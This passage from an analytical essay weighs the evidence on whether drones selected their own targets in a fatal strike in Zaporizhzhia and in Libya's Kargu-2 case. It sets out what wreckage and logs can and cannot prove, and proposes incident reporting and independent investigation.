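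The evidence of autonomous targeting is good but has some weak points. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw and photographed two other drones, which were largely intact. Ukrainian experts also examined the fatal drone, but outsiders have only Ukraine's word for that and for what the code contained. Because the drone crashed before it reached the station, nobody saw it head for a tank. The software may not have selected anything by then, unless a log stored in the module shows otherwise.

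What the software chose is also debatable. Hindustan Times describes operators who sent the drone to an area "without designating a target", but in Kramer's account they picked a particular station. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone could count as semi-autonomous if the station was the target and the tank only the aim point, but it was autonomous if its task was to hit any propane tank it found. The recognition code might be identical in both cases, since the difference lies in the task somebody set.

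Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were making decisions to strike. A machine may have decided to strike the tank, but a person decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Poor navigation around a building, rather than a wrong identification, seems to have caused these three deaths. A reviewer who asked only about the autonomous mode would miss both the person's decision and the navigation problem.

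Nobody outside Russia can say who authorised it. The readable code revealed categories of target, but no published account mentions a name, a unit or an order. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May, and local officials say the drones have repeatedly aimed at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. Such consistent targeting suggests a planned trial rather than one crew's experiment. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes the Molniya as a project that began with civilian engineers and volunteers before the state stepped in. The permission could have come from a ministry, a brigade commander or an officer helping a developer. The wreckage also can't show whether that person knew how badly the drone handled buildings.

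Later accounts can make the evidence look firmer than it is. An AI-generated entry in a public incident database, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), states that the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but people chose the station and the drone missed it. The entry draws on press coverage, much of which repeats the Times investigation, so the entry is not a second confirmation.

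### The Kargu-2 in Libya

There is much less evidence from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on the previous year's fighting there. The panel was monitoring an arms embargo, and its main concern with the Turkish-made Kargu-2 was that the weapon should not have been in the country. In a short passage on how forces allied with the government in Tripoli hunted convoys and retreating fighters, the panel described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link.

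The passage identifies no strike or victim and includes no code or flight log, although many news reports treated what it describes as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. "Programmed to attack" without a link could mean that the drones attacked without one, or only that they were able to.

STM, the manufacturer, knows the drone better than anyone but has a commercial reason to insist that an operator orders each attack. Its description of how customers should use the drone also doesn't prove how fighters in Libya used it. The drone may have had the capability the panel described, and crews may still have flown every attack by hand.

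The Kargu-2 has a radio link for its operator, so an antenna in the wreckage would be consistent with either account. Examining the hardware alone would therefore not have settled the dispute as easily as it did in Zaporizhzhia.

### Why the wreck rarely reveals the mode

An outsider who reaches the captain's road a week later has the same problem. The flour truck would look the same whether an operator had flown the drone into it, marked it for a target lock or let the drone search. Each further piece of evidence excludes something but leaves other explanations:

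| What an investigator finds | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| A crater and a burnt truck | Any mode |
| An antenna in the wreck | Remote operation, target lock or an autonomous search |
| No antenna and no fibre-optic cable | Preset coordinates, a target chosen before launch or an autonomous search |
| Radio signals until impact | Remote operation, or an autonomous search that an operator was watching |
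| Radio silence just before impact | A preset course, target lock after jamming or an autonomous search |
| Software that can recognise trucks | Any mode, unless a log shows that the software was choosing targets on this flight |

A drone's behaviour can add to the evidence of whether it selected its own target. Bondar judges that a Russian drone called the V2U selects its own targets, based on its missing communication parts, capable onboard computer and observed behaviour, such as groups of drones coordinating by visual markings. Several clues that agree are much stronger evidence than one. But a patient pilot could also make a single drone circle, ignore two vehicles and dive at a third.

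The log is therefore the best evidence of which mode a weapon was in, but outsiders rarely get it. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators learned as much as they did only because the attackers left the computer unencrypted. Newspapers have since published this, so Russia has an obvious reason to encrypt such computers in future.

### What would have helped?

A duty to report incidents would help most in a country that obeys it. An American brigade would have to tell Congress about the flour truck if it knew about the mistake and regarded it as an incident. It might not regard it as one, because the truck matched the target profile and the drone worked as its makers intended. It would be safer to require a report whenever an attack in autonomous mode may have harmed civilians, even if nothing malfunctioned.

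The American proposal would have made no difference in Zaporizhzhia or Libya, since neither Russia nor the forces in Tripoli answer to Congress. An international duty might have helped in Libya if Türkiye or its allies had complied, but Russia would very probably not have reported the Zaporizhzhia strike.

**Independent investigators.** An outside team would have been most useful in Zaporizhzhia, because Ukraine controls the site and the wreckage. The team could have copied the module's data, recorded which drone it came from and checked whether it had stored a selection before the crash. Russia would then have found it harder to dismiss the findings as an enemy's claims. The team still couldn't have discovered who gave the order unless the data identified that person.

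In Libya, investigators would have needed an intact drone soon after an attack, preferably with its control station, to establish whether that version had an autonomous mode and perhaps whether a crew had activated it. Even independent investigators would probably have learned little months later, when the crews had gone and the drones were in pieces.

Independent investigations also need qualified staff. The American civilian-protection centre had relevant specialists, but its remaining staff are reportedly not allowed to investigate the most important cases. Giving them access to records of mode switches would be quicker than creating a new body, though because the centre belongs to the Pentagon, its findings would convince fewer people abroad.

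A full switch record would be useful to an enemy, so a state could show it only to a small group of cleared investigators, who would publish only their conclusions, for instance that an officer had ordered autonomous mode and that the drone stayed inside its limits. Altmann's trusted intermediary could confirm that the record was authentic.

This might have settled the Libyan dispute. STM could have demonstrated the software without exposing it to competitors, and the force that flew the drones could have supplied its control-station logs, if it kept any. A log showing an operator's command just before a strike would have supported the company's account of that strike, though not of the others.

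In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine could have let foreign specialists read the code in confidence and kept quiet about the missing encryption, which could have protected its best source. The public would then have had to trust the conclusions without seeing the evidence, which is a lot to ask in wartime. Even then, the mission file, with whatever name is on it, would still be in Russia.
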